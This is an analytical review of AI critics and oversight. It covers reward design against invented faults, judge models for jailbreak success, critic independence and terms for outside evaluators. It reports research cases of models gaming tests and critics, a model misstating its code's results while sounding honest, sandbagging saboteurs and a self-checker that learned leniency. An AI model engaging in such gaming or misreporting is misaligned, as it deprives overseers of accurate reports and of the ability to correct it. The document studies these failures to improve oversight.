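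Some of the models' errors have little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, although both they and the researchers had been told not to focus on this. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs that came from different questions. If that figure and the 60% overall come from the same runs, it agreed on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question. An error this consistent may be fairly easy to correct. Hiding the question raised models' accuracy on those pairs by 17 points, though 18 pairs is a very small sample.

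The 77% is weaker support for human judges than it appears. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, which is about chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% for strongly confident judgments, and the benchmark then kept only the pairs with clear differences in score. The models judged without discussion. Baig and colleagues also score models by their agreement with people, so a model with better judgment than the researchers would score lower wherever it disagreed with them.

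The discussion transcripts help show what a person adds. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a model could presumably catch. In another 23%, the researchers expected different things to be true, such as how widely a technique would work. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. A critic can inform that judgment, but evidence about the proposal can't settle how much each criterion should count.

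Models do much better when they can see experimental results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments on eight AI research problems, and a separate coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computation as the best human expert on each problem to reach the same score, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of an expert's attempt. The uncertainty is large, but the result suggests a model can choose good experiments when it can learn from their results. *rTaste* (2026) reports a related weakness in research agents, which were worse at judging their own proposals than at coming up with useful ones.

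### The case for fewer human decisions

The simplest objection is that people are slow. To get through all 2,100 records in his two hours, Bowman would have had to read one about every three and a half seconds. He could be quick only because he relied on the agent's scores to choose which records to read, so the agent had in effect cleared most of the records without him.

Anthropic's automated alignment researchers are AI agents that try to repair one kind of misbehaviour in a model at a time. Anthropic argues that human researchers' time limits progress on such repairs, and that fallible human judgment can let the agents' mistakes through. It considers this work comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark measures whether a repair works. The strength of this argument depends on the quality of the benchmark, which rests on the judgment of the people who wrote it and may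 be as easy to exploit as the ones BenchJack attacked.

People also reject correct findings, as the blue team in the sandbagging game did when it distrusted the probes that pointed to Cedar. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a case where a correct finding was almost rejected. An automated grader had marked some of Claude Fable 5.2's runs as cheating. peralice skimmed them and suspected bugs in the grader, because the model's account of its work seemed honest. A closer look showed that the grader was right and that the model had misstated the numbers in its own code.

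This is one researcher's tentative report on a few days' work, but the mistake is easy to make. A reviewer who can't follow the code, or has no time to, relies on the target's explanation of it, which may be very convincing. Requiring a person's approval adds little protection in such cases unless that person checks the witness directly.

### What each side would hand to a machine

Both sides would let machines search for faults, and neither needs a person to confirm that a program crashed. Those who want people to decide would have a person rule on the questions that no program can settle, including whether an alleged bug is real, how much it matters and what the disputed claim meant. A person would also decide whether to release a model, as in Anthropic's test, where Bowman wrote that he would try hard to block broad deployment of the saboteurs.

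People who disagree with this view would let critics decide any question that a benchmark can settle, including whether a repair to a model worked. Some would go further. Marro and colleagues send a person only the disputes on which their judge models disagree. Baig and colleagues think models could substitute for researchers' feedback on proposals if they predicted expert judgments well, but none of the models they tested does so yet.

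It is hardest to decide whether people or machines should judge a finding when no program can check it but several judge models agree on it. In 2024, contractors improved CriticGPT's critiques by deleting many of its comments. If newer critics invent far fewer bugs, it may no longer be worth paying a contractor for 50 minutes of review. To find out, a developer could take a random sample of the verdicts that machines reached alone, have people judge the same evidence without seeing those verdicts, and count how often they disagree with the machines.

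## Whether a critic can be rewarded for finding faults without inventing them

CriticGPT learned to write critiques that people would rate highly, and it invented bugs as well as finding them. Suppose a developer instead rewards a critic for accuracy by giving it one point for each wrong answer it flags. If 20 out of 100 answers are wrong, an honest critic that finds 15 of them earns 15 points. A critic that flags all 100 without reading them earns 20, so training would favour it.

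The obvious fix is to subtract a point for each false alarm. A critic that flags everything then gains 20 points and loses 80, for a total of −60, while the honest critic keeps its 15. If each false alarm loses c points, a flag raises the expected score only when the chance of a real fault is above c/(1 + c), which is 50% for a penalty of one point and 80% for a penalty of four. Raising the penalty reduces false alarms, but it also reduces recall, and a critic whose confidence never reaches the threshold scores best by flagging nothing.

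This repair rewards the critic for a flag regardless of the reason it gives. Suppose step 7 of a proof is false, but the critic flags the proof because of step 3, which is sound. The critic is still rewarded, but a person who checks step 3 will find nothing wrong there and may then accept the proof. The critic might even earn rewards this way regularly, by noticing that a proof looks careless without finding any error in it.

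### Rewarding the reasons as well

The Chinese company DeepSeek met exactly this fault when it trained a critic of mathematical proofs. As Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, explain, experts first gave each proof a score of 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The critic had to list the problems in a proof and predict its score. Its reward was

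R = R_format · R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

Here, s is the expert's score and s′ is the critic's score. R_format is 1 if the critique has the required parts and 0 if it does not. A critic that gave a fatally flawed proof a score of 0 earned the full reward, regardless of which problems it listed.

The team's remedy was a second model, a "meta-verifier", that checks critiques. Experts graded a set of critiques on whether the reported problems existed and justified the score, and the second model learned to predict those grades. Its grade then became a third factor in the critic's reward:

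R = R_format · R_score · R_meta

Because the factors multiply, a correct score that rests on an invented problem gets no reward if the second model grades the critique 0. After this change, the average grade of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back from training. The critic predicted scores as accurately as before, so checking its reasons made it neither better nor worse at telling good proofs from bad ones.

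### What stops the second model from being gamed?

The second model gave the grades of 0.85 and 0.96, and the critic's reward also depended on that model's judgments. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the critic learning to suit that model's grading. Experts could measure how much by grading critiques from before and after the change without knowing which were which.

Shao and colleagues also didn't keep the two models separate. They trained the improved critic to do both jobs, so a misunderstanding that leads it to invent a problem could also lead it to confirm that problem.

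There were some safeguards, since the experts' grades remained part of the training data and checking a stated problem is easier than finding one. Human graders also gave the final system's proofs 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. This result is good evidence that the critic was useful in training, but weaker evidence that the faults it cited were real, because a proof-writing model can learn a lot from correct scores even when some of the explanations are wrong.

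In the last two rounds of training, models replaced the human graders. The critic examined each proof many times, and the second model voted on each problem it reported. If no problem survived the votes, the proof received a score of 1. Shao and colleagues checked that these labels agreed well with expert judgment, but a proof with an error that every critique missed would have entered the training data labeled as correct.

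Other model-based rewards have failed badly in experiments. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a critic's step-by-step verdict as the reward. Without strict rules about format, the model learned to append an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The critic assessed the appended problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real problems fell nearly to zero. When the reward included the share of correct steps, the model split simple operations into many tiny steps. Under another formula, it put its whole solution into a single step.

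Format rules stopped the first trick, and training with the critic then gave better results than training with an answer key (47.4% against 43.9%, averaged over six benchmarks). A model can evidently serve as a good reward once people have found and blocked the tricks. But Rahman and colleagues could detect the tricks because they had correct answers to compare with, and a developer training a critic of open-ended work may have none.

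Majority voting did not solve the problem either. Rahman and colleagues rewarded the model for agreeing with the majority of its own 16 attempts. This worked at first but collapsed after 150 training steps, when the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

### Asking for a fault that something else can confirm

A developer can avoid grading a critic's explanations by rewarding the critic only when an outside check confirms the specific fault it names. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), short for reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic, trains a writing model and a critic against each other. The critic reads the writer's output and names one thing that is probably wrong, such as a date in a biography or an input that a program handles badly. A validator then compares the date with Wikipedia or checks the program on that input. If the fault is real, the critic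 earns 1 and the writer 0; otherwise the scores are reversed. Under this scoring, a critic would earn nothing for blaming step 3 when the error is in step 7.

The method raised the share of correct facts in one writing model's eight-sentence biographies from 65.3% to 88.9%. A rival method that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed nearly six times as many checks. The improvement depended on the validator's verdicts. When Wu and colleagues replaced them with random ones in an experiment with a smaller model, the share of correct facts fell slightly below that of the untrained model.

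The critic kept making false accusations throughout training. Late in training, about 60% of the facts it challenged in biographies were correct, and only about 40% of its tests for programs exposed a real error. The validator rejected the false accusations, so RLAC makes invented faults mostly harmless but not rare. That is good enough when checks take little effort, but it would be much less attractive if a person had to check each accusation.

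Part of the problem is that this critic must always report a fault, even when the output is fine. A critic needs some way to earn reward when there are no faults to find. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes a related problem with a critic that had to tell a model's answers from an expert's. As the model approached the expert's level, the critic could only guess, and training became unstable. The paper therefore has the critic compare the two answers side by side and lets it call a tie, an option that proved crucial to performance.

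### Treating each criticism as a statistical test

An earlier system, *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024), used statistics as the outside check. It critiqued scientific models, meaning sets of equations that describe data, such as the levels of radon gas in houses. A language model proposed quantities that the equations might get wrong, such as how much more radon levels vary in basements than on the first floor, and wrote code to compute each one.

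CriticAL computes the quantity from the real data and from many artificial datasets generated by the equations. If only 1 in 1,000 artificial datasets gives a value at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.001, and the equations probably misrepresent that aspect of the data.

A critic that proposes enough tests will eventually find a discrepancy by luck. If it runs 24 independent tests on a sound model and counts any p-value of 0.05 or less as a fault, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. CriticAL therefore applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. A p-value must then be about 0.002 or less to count as a fault, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. Automated critics in general need a correction like this because they can produce more complaints with almost no effort.

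In one trial, the team generated radon data that depended on the floor and on uranium levels, then gave CriticAL a model that left out the floor. CriticAL produced 20 criticisms and kept the 5 that passed the statistical test. Four of these identified the missing floor, and the fifth described a real mismatch without identifying its cause. In separate trials with sound models, the false alarm rate closely followed the chosen threshold. This is unusually direct evidence against invented faults, because the team made the data and knew which faults were real.

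The method needs a target that can generate data to compare with real data, and it can test only numerical claims. For example, it could test an auditing agent's claim that a model lies more often to inexperienced users, but not a claim that one argument is weak. CriticAL also has a language model explain each result in words. The statistical test does not check that explanation, so it could still contain an invented reason.

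### When no program can check the fault

For open-ended work, developers have to rely on other models to some extent. *EnGRICH* (2026) concerns critics that compare two responses and say which is better. A separate model, which does not change during training, checks the critique against a fixed list of points. Suppose one point is that response B contains a multiplication error. A critic that prefers response A because B is "less detailed" may have reached the right verdict, but it gets no credit for that point. This is a sensible defence against invented reasons, but a critic also gets no credit for real faults that are missing from the list, and such faults are often the most valuable to find.

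*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) also evaluates what happens after the critique. A judge model assesses whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the writing model acted on it, and whether that aspect of the work improved. An invented weakness should fail the last test because fixing it improves nothing. But the judge model decides whether the work improved, so a critic could still do well by recommending changes that the judge wrongly rates as improvements.

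### Attacks that only fool the judge

Attackers can also be rewarded for inventing faults. GPT-Red was rewarded only for attacks that achieved a set goal within the rules, but a judge model often has to decide whether an attack succeeded. If the judge mistakes a harmless reply for a harmful one, the attacker is rewarded for a fault that doesn't exist.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests how well judge models tell harmful replies from harmless ones. The researchers attacked four models, used one judge model to select replies that looked harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. Judge models from earlier research did only slightly better than chance on average. Many attacks had appeared to succeed only because the judge mistook harmless replies for harmful ones.

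Making more attempts worsens the problem. If a judge wrongly flags 1 harmless reply in 1,000, an attacker that makes 10,000 attempts will collect about ten false successes against a model that never produces a harmful reply. One attack in the study works much like this. It can make 10,000 attempts at a single request, and it keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful.

The paper proposes multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of its "harmful" verdicts that people confirm. A reported rate of 60% becomes 30% if people confirm half of the verdicts. This corrects only for false successes. People saw only the replies the first judge had flagged, so their labels can't measure how many harmful replies it missed. They also counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not work, so the corrected rate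 may still overstate the real danger.

A panel of judges can filter out false successes with fewer resources. Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence used one in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which tested three Anthropic models. A fast scoring model flagged apparent successes during the attacks, and five judge models from different companies reviewed them afterwards. A success counted only if at least four judges confirmed it.

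Between 15.5% and 93.8% of the flagged successes survived, depending on the attack and the target. A different model did the first scoring in the runs with the 93.8% figure, so the range probably reflects differences between the first scorers as much as differences between the attacks. An attacker's own count of successes can be several times too high.

A panel's strictness depends on its members. In an earlier panel of three, one judge confirmed nearly everything. In the panel of five, Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20.0% of the cases, while the other four judges each confirmed between 58.3% and 66.5%. Because Gemini rejected most cases, a success usually counted only if all four of the others agreed. Gemini may have been too strict or the others too lenient. We can't tell which from the votes alone, so a panel still needs a sample of human labels.

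### Many versions of one attack

An attacker can also inflate its count of faults by repeating a trick that works. Padmakumar and colleagues warn that an attacker rewarded by a general detector of harmful content may draw out only profanity, even though the detector can recognise other kinds of harm.

Repetition also makes a critic easier to evade. In one of their coding experiments, Wu and colleagues stopped training the critic but kept training the model it criticised. Over three rounds, the share of the critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, as its tests became minor variations on earlier ones. The model learned to evade these tests by simplifying its programs instead of fixing bugs. When the critic's training continued too, the share stayed above 39%.

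Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, require the attacker to explain its success as well as achieve it. Before each attempt, the system writes down why the attack should work and what result would prove that explanation wrong. It keeps an explanation only if it has at least three confirmations, including at least one from a successful attack, and (confirmations + 1)/(tests + 2) is at least 0.6. An explanation with three confirmations meets that threshold after four tests (0.67) but not after five (0.57). The researchers then try the surviving explanations on new cases, with one attempt at each case.

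The system includes a critic that periodically audits the collected explanations for reward hacking, gaps in coverage and poor hypotheses. Removing this critic lowered the success rate during the search from 74.0% to 72.5%, but lowered the success rate on new cases by 17.8 percentage points. Because the critic has several jobs, we can't attribute the whole drop to reward hacking. But the comparison is a strong argument for scoring attackers on cases they did not practise on, since almost none of the drop on new cases would have been visible in the search results.

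### Training one model to cheat and another to catch it

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) look for ways to cheat a fixed reward model before using it in ordinary training. One language model, the Hacker, learns to get high scores from the reward model by any means. A small classifier, the Auditor, reads the reward model's internal activity and learns to tell the Hacker's exploits from good responses. The Hacker gets a higher reward when the Auditor misses its exploits, so each has to adapt to the other.

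The team then trains an ordinary model and reduces its reward whenever the Auditor is suspicious:

gated reward = R · A^γ

The reduced reward is R × A^γ, where R is the reward model's score, A is the Auditor's estimate of the chance that the response is genuine, and γ sets how severe the reduction is. In one test, genuine responses and exploits had similar average rewards, 0.91 and 0.89, but the Auditor's average estimates were 0.89 and 0.21. With γ = 2, the reward would fall to 0.91 × 0.89², or about 0.72, for a typical genuine response and to 0.89 × 0.21², or about 0.04, for a typical exploit.

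On coding tasks, ordinary training led Llama-3.1-8B to game the tests 56.9% of the time. With the Auditor, this fell to 18.4%, and the model solved slightly more problems. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's exploits reduced the rate less, to 32.3%. Even with the Auditor, the rate remained well above the 3.8% measured before any of this training.

The Auditor stays fixed while the ordinary model trains, which seems risky given how quickly Wu and colleagues' fixed critic became less effective. Beigi and colleagues reply that the Auditor has already faced an opponent trained to evade it, and their results support this for the kinds of cheating it was trained on. It was much weaker on unfamiliar kinds. Auditors trained on flattery or padded answers did only a little better than chance at recognising gamed code.

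Developers could use the same method on critics. A Hacker would learn to invent faults that earn reward, and an Auditor would learn to spot them. This is still a proposal, because the experiments covered only flattery, padding and gamed code. It would also require access to the reward model's internals, which outside testers rarely have.

### How directly researchers have tested each remedy

The table shows what each remedy against invented faults has been tested on, and who or what decided whether it had worked.

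| Remedy | Tested on | What judged the result |
|---|---|---|
| A second model checks the reasons (DeepSeekMath-V2) | A critic of proofs | The second model itself |
| An outside validator confirms the fault (RLAC) | Critics of biographies and code | Wikipedia and tests |
| Statistical tests (CriticAL) | A critic of scientific models | Data with known faults |
| A panel of judges | Attackers | The panel's own votes |
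| Adversarial reward auditing | Models that answer users | Benchmarks and judge models |

Outside validators and statistical tests have the best evidence behind them, but they apply to the fewest claims. The second model in DeepSeekMath-V2 could in principle check a much wider range of criticisms, so it would be especially valuable for experts to compare critiques from before and after that model was introduced.

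### Critics that learn to approve

A critic can also fail by finding too few faults, and the risk is greatest when its approval serves as another model's reward. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) studied an extreme case in which one model both wrote and checked the responses. The model checked each response against a list of requirements for that request, and its reward was based on the share it judged satisfied. A separate program measured how well the responses actually followed the instructions.

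Over 400 training steps, the reward rose while the real score fell from 73.9% to 55.1%. The model had learned to answer "yes" to almost every item on the checklist. Because the writer and the checker were the same network, training could raise the reward by improving the responses or by making the checker more lenient, and nothing in the reward favoured improving the responses.

Dash and colleagues stabilised training by giving the checker examples with known answers and recent responses on which its repeated votes had largely agreed. They also took several votes on each item and penalised "yes" votes on responses that had failed overall. With these measures, the real score rose to 77.0%.

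A separate, stronger checker did better, reaching 82.4% in a longer run. When a fixed copy of the original model did the checking, the score stayed at 73.8%. Separating the checker from the writer therefore prevented the collapse, but the improvement came from using a stronger checker.

Models often flag too few of their own errors at first. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a model trained to critique itself only by imitating examples flagged 4% of its answers as wrong when 27% were, so it caught at most 15% of its wrong answers. After further training that also rewarded accurate critiques, it flagged 21% when 29% were wrong.

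Shao and colleagues saw the same leniency when their proof-writing model assessed its own proofs, so they rewarded it for reporting errors. The proof counts for 76% of the reward and the self-assessment for 24%. A model that writes a worthless proof and correctly says so can get 0.24, while one that claims the proof is perfect gets 0. A correct proof with an accurate assessment gets 1, so the model gets less reward for writing a bad proof and reporting its errors than for writing a correct one and assessing it accurately.

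Some developers reward a critic only for its effect on another model's next draft. *Critique-RL* (2025) reports that this tends to produce critics that are too cautious, encouraging the other model to leave its answers alone, or too aggressive. Its method first trains the critic to tell right answers from wrong ones, then rewards it for improving them while preserving the first skill. Revised answers were more accurate with this method than with rewards for the effect alone.

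*ReCrit* (2026) builds a similar balance into a single reward function. The largest reward is for turning a wrong answer into a right one, and the largest penalty is for the reverse. There is a small penalty for leaving a wrong answer wrong and a small reward for leaving a right answer right. That small reward encourages a critic to leave sound work alone, which a reward only for flagging faults would not do.

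## Whether a critic can be independent of the model it attacks

When people check one another's work, their independence usually depends on pay, reputation, liability and rivalry. An auditor who misses a fraud may lose clients or face a lawsuit, and competitors have a reason to point out the mistake. These safeguards work badly when companies choose and pay their own auditors, because the most lenient auditor tends to get the work.

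Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants with high pollution potential had to hire a private firm every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. No firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the usual cost of taking all the measurements, so auditors were presumably skipping some.

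The experiment covered 473 plants and put about half of them under new rules for two years. Each of these plants got a randomly assigned auditor, who was paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the rechecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

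Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported readings below the legal limit, often only just below it. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to do this. In response, the plants cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

Some firms audited plants under both sets of rules at the same time, and the difference remained when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, so the rules changed how truthfully a given firm reported. They introduced the new rules together, so they can't say how much each one contributed, although they have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped.

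### What can replace a salary and a career

An AI critic has no salary to lose and no licence for a regulator to withdraw. Its closest equivalent to a salary is the reward it receives in training. A tester can keep a record of each critic's accuracy, which partly substitutes for a reputation, but the record may not apply to the next version of the model. Only the people and companies that run the critic can be held liable. Rivalry is easier to reproduce, since a tester can use a competitor's model as the critic.

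A critic can have four kinds of independence. It has independence of information if it does not see the target's reasoning or the result that its users hope for. It has independence of origin if it has a different developer, training data or base model. It has independence of objective if it earns no reward when the claim survives. It has independence of control if the company whose model it attacks does not choose the critic, set its budget or decide whether to publish its report.

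A critic can have one kind of independence without another. If a company uses a rival's model to critique its own product and then files the report away, the critic has independence of origin but not of control.

### Keeping the target's reasoning from the critic

Independence of information is the easiest kind to arrange, because a tester can start the critic in a new conversation with only the claim and the work. One reason to leave out the target's account of its work is that it can be persuasive. In the case peralice described, a model's honest-sounding account nearly convinced a researcher that a correct grader was faulty, and such an account might mislead a critic too.

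As a precaution, Mao and colleagues have the critic that audits their attacker's explanations start each audit with no memory of the earlier conversation. But the critic still reads the recent conclusions of the agents it audits. It also runs on the same underlying model as they do, so it remains prone to any mistakes that model tends to make.

Hiding the target's reasoning from the critic may also hide the best evidence of a fault. Some of the evidence against the saboteurs that Bowman identified came from their private reasoning. A tester could get most of the benefits of both hiding and showing the reasoning by asking the critic for a verdict on the work alone, then showing it the reasoning and asking for a second verdict. If the critic withdraws an objection without answering it, it was probably swayed by the target's account.

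### Critics that share blind spots

It is harder to find a critic that makes different mistakes from the target. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) studied more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would have agreed a third of the time.

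Agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or a base architecture, and also between accurate models. The last result is a problem because testers want accurate critics. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong answers are closer to being right than others, so there may be good reasons for accurate models to choose them. Even so, a critic that tends to choose the same wrong answers as its target is a poor check on it.

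*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) examined how this similarity affects judging, using a measure that also takes account of the probability each model gives to each answer. Judge models gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. Earlier research had found that judge models rate their own outputs too highly, a bias called self-preference, and this result extends the bias to outputs from similar models. Using another company's judge model therefore removes only part of the problem.

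Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't measure how similar today's best models are. If the trend has continued, it is now harder to find a strong critic whose mistakes differ from those of the model it attacks.

Adding critics helps less when they share blind spots. Suppose some work contains 100 faults and each of five critics finds 60 of them. If their misses are unrelated, the chance that all five miss a particular fault is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so together they will miss about one fault. Now suppose that 30 of the faults are of a kind that none of the five can detect, and that each critic finds 60 of the other 70. Together they now miss at least 30 faults, while two critics with unrelated misses would miss only about 16.

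Agreement between critics is weaker evidence when they share misconceptions. Suppose five critics each wrongly flag 10% of sound results. If their errors are unrelated, all five will flag the same sound result about once in 100,000 cases. If half of each critic's false alarms come from a misconception that all five share, they will all flag the same sound result about once in 20 cases. Marro and colleagues bar the models involved in a dispute from judging it. This excludes judges with a direct stake, but the remaining judges may still share misconceptions with the models in the dispute.

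Real critics fall between these extremes. BenchGuard's five models together found many more of the known issues than the best one did alone, so using several models can help a lot. But the strongest available model isn't always the best one to add. If the first critic finds 60 of 100 faults, a second critic that finds 70, including 55 of the same ones, adds 15. A weaker critic that finds 50, including 30 of the same ones, adds 20.

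### A critic with no stake in the answer

A critic rewarded for approving work becomes lenient, as Dash and colleagues' checker did. Rewarding a critic only for finding faults may lead it to invent them, so giving it an independent objective takes more than rewarding it for attacking.

The Gujarat experiment suggests that a better arrangement is to reward accuracy and measure it with random rechecks. Someone outside the project could recheck a random sample of an automated critic's verdicts, and the developer could reward the critic according to how many were right. The sample has to include results that the critic approved, because rechecking only its flags would penalize false alarms but not missed faults.

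A critic can also become lenient without any reward for leniency. A developer may try several versions of a critic and keep the one whose reports seem most reasonable. If the developer believes its model is safe, a version that agrees may seem more reasonable than one that doesn't. Repeating this choice over many versions could select for leniency even if everyone involved is honest.

### How to check a critic for bias

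A model is easier to test for bias than a person because it starts each new conversation with no memory of the last one. A tester can give it the same case many times and change one detail at a time, whereas a human auditor who saw the same factory twice under different names would probably notice.

To test whether a critic favours its own developer's models, a tester could show it each of 200 patches twice, once labelled as the work of its developer's model and once as the work of a rival's. The patches are identical, so any consistent difference in what the critic flags comes from the labels. The tester can check whether a user's hoped-for result affects the critic in a similar way, by telling it in half the runs that its user expects the patch to be sound and in the other half that its user expects a fault.

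Swapping labels doesn't change a patch's style, so it won't detect a bias towards a familiar style. To detect that bias, the tester needs matched pairs, each consisting of a sound patch and a copy with one planted flaw. The table gives invented results for a critic that examined 100 unlabelled pairs from each of two models, its own developer's and a rival's.

| | Own developer's patches | Rival's patches |
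|---|---|---|
| Faulty patches flagged | 65 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Sound patches flagged | 5 of 100 | 15 of 100 |

This critic is more lenient towards its own developer's work, as it flags fewer patches there whether or not they are faulty. If it had flagged 10 sound patches in each group, the 15-point gap in the first row would more likely be due to trouble finding faults in code that resembles its own than to leniency. With samples of this size, a gap of less than about 12 points in the first row could easily be due to chance.

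Even when nobody knows which results are faulty, a tester can compare critics from different developers on the same results. Suppose company A's critic flags 10% of A's results and 25% of B's, while company B's critic flags 20% of A's and 15% of B's. A difference in quality alone should lead both critics to flag the same company's results more often. Here each critic flags its own developer's results less often, so at least one critic is biased or has a blind spot, though the comparison doesn't show which one.

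Comparing critics requires targets from several developers. In Franco's panel, Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed far fewer successful attacks than the other four judges, but all three targets were Anthropic models, so the votes couldn't show whether Gemini was strict with all models or only with Anthropic's. Comparing critics also can't reveal a fault that all of them miss.

### Choosing the critic and publishing the report

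A critic could pass all these checks and still be of little use if the company whose model it attacks can choose which report to publish. Suppose each critic approves a faulty model 20% of the time. If the company tries ten critics whose errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one approves the model is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The company may only need to rewrite a critic's instructions to get a different one, whereas a factory in Gujarat that wanted a favourable auditor had to find and pay one. The company can guard against the suspicion that it picked a favourable report by naming the critic, the instructions and the budget in advance, and publishing the result of every run.

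Letting a rival do the testing is another way to take control from the company. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models (OpenAI, 2025). VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as arguing that test scenarios can vary in so many ways that no single team could explore all the useful ideas.

In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's o3 model came out as better aligned than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which doesn't suggest simple favouritism. Still, this was a fairly easy test of independence because the models were already public, so a bad result could not delay their release. Each company also knew that the other was about to publish findings about its models, which may have encouraged both to be polite. Rivals are also unlikely to give each other access to training methods and unreleased models, where some of the most important evidence would be.

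### Terms for outside evaluators

Companies have more often given that kind of access to outside organisations. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit, test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

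In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the tools that its own risk teams use. Dmytro Sizov (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. The comparison makes METR look more independent than it is, because Anthropic chose METR and banks don't choose their inspectors.

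A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table compares the terms of three of the arrangements at the two companies.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Four months, within an agreed scope | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected tests |
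| What the company may have removed | Information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator may say about removals | Whether it thinks they are justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

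The right to describe what is missing from a report is valuable because readers might otherwise mistake a heavily edited report for a complete one. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and an essential part of the agreement. METR had already gone further in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), for which its staff read the full report and gave an opinion on each of the five redactions Anthropic planned.

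OpenAI's agreements contain some tighter restrictions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. The complete findings, including any serious faults in those models, will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any requests for more access, although Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

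Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo Research can't publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This is a real protection, but readers still wouldn't learn what the employee said.

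OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages and can speak freely only to employees OpenAI approved in advance. She argues in MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

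*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. The delay is sensible when a finding would help attackers. It is harder to justify when the finding is that OpenAI's tests are poor, because the public may be relying on those tests in the meantime.

### What evaluators have published so far

METR has shown that it will contradict a company that gives it access. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. It then published an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's changes to the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible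 that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Access to private documents made some of this criticism possible. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version also said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". An evaluator with only the public report would have had no reason to object.

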